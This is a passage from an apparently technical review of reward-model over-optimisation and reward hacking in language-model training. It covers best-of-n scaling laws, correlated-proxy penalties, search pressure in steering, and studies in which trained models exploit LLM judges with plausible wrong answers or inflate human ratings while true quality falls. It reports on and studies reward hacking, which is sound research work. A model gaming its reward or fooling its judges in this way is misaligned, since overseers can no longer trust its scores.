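where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, which gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, quality peaks at d = a/2b = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 148 answers. It returns to its starting level at d = 4, or about 24 million answers.

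Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data for n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data raised the gold score that optimisation could reach. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Its gold score was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, so the fitted curves describe a judge score directly.

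Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, as n grows, quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that quality changes direction at most once, which would let a researcher find the best n by judging answers at only a few values of n. The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose that the good answers are those between the 85th and 95th percentiles of the metric, plus those in the top 0.01%. The answer with the highest metric value among n is then good 40% of the time with n = 10, 1.6% with n = 100 and 63% with n = 10,000. A single peak is guaranteed if average quality has at most one peak as the metric rises, which is plausible for many metrics but needs checking.

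The main revision concerns the amount of preference data, for which the 2022 study found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation has nothing reliable left to exploit. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 11%, so collecting more labels justifies only slightly harder optimisation.

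They tested the dependence on M with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, choosing from up to 8,192 answers. With noise-free labels, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. Slow growth is well supported, but the square root is less certain because plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model (99.0% against 99.2%).

Over-optimisation still occurs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same rise and fall in standard best-of-n selection and counters it with a penalty based on pessimism, which means assuming low rewards where evidence is thin. Refitting the reward model to the model's current answers also helps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation shrank with each round, but that the improvements began to level off after three rounds. *Off-Policy Corrected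 Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) avoids collecting new labels by giving more weight to existing labels on answers that resemble the model's current ones. This can only work if the old sample contains such answers.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this problem, which it calls reward hacking, in terms of policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to different answers. A metric is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true objective on a reference policy's behaviour, where the reference policy might be the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the metric has a lower true score than the reference policy.

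This test for reward hacking is stricter than the one for over-optimisation. On the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.25, over-optimisation begins at d = 2, where quality starts to fall, but reward hacking begins only at d = 4, where quality drops below that of the original model.

Their theorem limits how misleading a metric with correlation r can be. With both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy,

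true gain ≥ (1/r) × (metric gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

Here χ² measures how far the new policy π has moved from the reference policy π₀. For each answer the new policy might write, take the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Then χ² is the average of these ratios under the new policy, minus 1. The theorem suggests maximising

average metric − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the metric under the reference policy. A metric that tracks the objective closely needs a smaller penalty.

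The metric that overrates one answer in 1,000 by 10 shows how the penalty works. It has r = 0.95 and σ = 1.05, so λ = 0.32. The table compares two policies with the reference.

| New policy | True gain | Metric gain | Penalty λ√χ² | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only answers with quality above 1 | 1.53 | 1.52 | 0.73 | 1.84 |
| Writes only the overrated answers | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 6.91 |

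The χ² penalty cancels the false gain exactly and leaves a net gain of 0.79 for the better policy. No KL penalty can do both. Its coefficient would have to exceed 1.67 for the better policy to beat the overrated answers, but above 0.82 the better policy scores worse than no change. The penalties differ because χ² grows in proportion to the probability ratio, while KL divergence grows only with its logarithm.

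In practice the difference was much smaller. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and measured quality with a larger one. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty gave 16.81 and with the best χ² penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Some form of χ² penalty also performed best in three of their four other environments, which included traffic control and insulin dosing. But they chose the best strength for each penalty using the true score, which a researcher relying on a proxy wouldn't have.

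The formula for λ also requires r, and rare errors are easy to miss when estimating it. In the example, a sample of 100 answers would contain no overrated answer 90% of the time, and the estimated correlation would then be 1 and the penalty zero. For steering, r depends on the reference too, so a correlation measured in a sweep over one feature may not hold for answers produced by steering eight features at once.

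### How much pressure a small search exerts

Someone tuning only a layer and a steering strength might object that these dangers apply only to training. A search over 110 settings seems too small to find a metric's weak spots, and a judge can check the winning setting before anyone uses it.

Testing only a small number of candidates gives limited protection against overstated quality. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that if errors are no heavier-tailed than a normal distribution with variance v, choosing the highest-scoring of K candidates overstates quality by at most √(2v·log K) on average, apart from any constant offset. The limit for a grid of 110 candidates is 3.1 standard deviations of error, more than half the limit of 5.3 for a million candidates. Averaging over 32 answers per setting reduces random errors almost sixfold, but it doesn't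 reduce an error that affects every answer at a setting.

A small search is much safer against rare errors in the metric. If the metric badly overrates one candidate in 1,000, a search over 110 candidates has a 10% chance of including one of these. A training run that scores 40,000 answers, as the BLEU experiments did, would include about 40, and training would then make them more common. Changing one strength also gives a model far fewer ways to raise the metric than changing billions of weights does.

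The judge's final check catches a winner that the metric overrated, but it can't recover good settings that the search discarded. Louapre's auxiliary cost probably scores the unsteered model better than a well-steered one, so a search using only that cost could produce a shortlist of settings that barely steer the model. The judge would reject them all, and the researcher would have to start again. Having the judge also score a few randomly chosen discarded settings would reveal the problem.

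The reply is therefore mostly right for a grid search over one or two numbers, where the worst likely outcome is wasted effort. It is weaker when each result determines what to try next. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to such searches only if the errors stay equally well behaved whatever the search has already found. Bayesian optimisation may break this condition because it returns to regions where the metric was high, including those where it was high only because of error. The reply fails when the metric is used to learn a whole steering vector, which has thousands of entries.

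### Judges can be over-optimised too

A final judge check is only as good as the judge, which is a stand-in for human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used LLM judges as the reward for creative writing. The reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It was correct on 79% of new pairs. Smaller judges learned from its verdicts and then chose between pairs of stories during training.

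A writing model trained with a tuned 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasons before giving its verdict, rose to 803 Elo points under the reference judge and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the model at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its later self. By the time it had fallen to 501, a model trained with the untuned version of the same judge had reached 542, even though the untuned judge agreed with the reference on only 60.0% of story pairs, compared with 83.2% for the tuned one.

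Judges that reason were more accurate on existing stories at every size, but judges that give only a verdict produced better writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so this doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit. The reference is also a model, and a limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Still, the finding agrees with the BLEU results, where a metric's agreement with people on existing answers poorly predicted how well training on it would work.

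Over-optimised answers can look normal. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploits LLM judges of school-level maths problems, and that the answers that fool them are ordinary wrong solutions, which a researcher looking only for gibberish would miss.

Using several judges helps only as far as their errors differ. If J judges have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of c, the variance of their average error is

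σ²(1/J + c(J − 1)/J)

With five judges and c = 0.5, this is 0.6σ², and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 0.5σ². Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal the error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that judge scores alone cannot identify shared errors, so detecting them requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer.

Human ratings have the same weakness. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment in which human evaluators' scores for a model rose by 9.4 points after it was trained on human preferences, while an oracle reward, which measured actual performance, fell by 1.8. When an answer can be checked against facts or by running a program, that check is a safer final test than approval from an LLM judge or a human reader.
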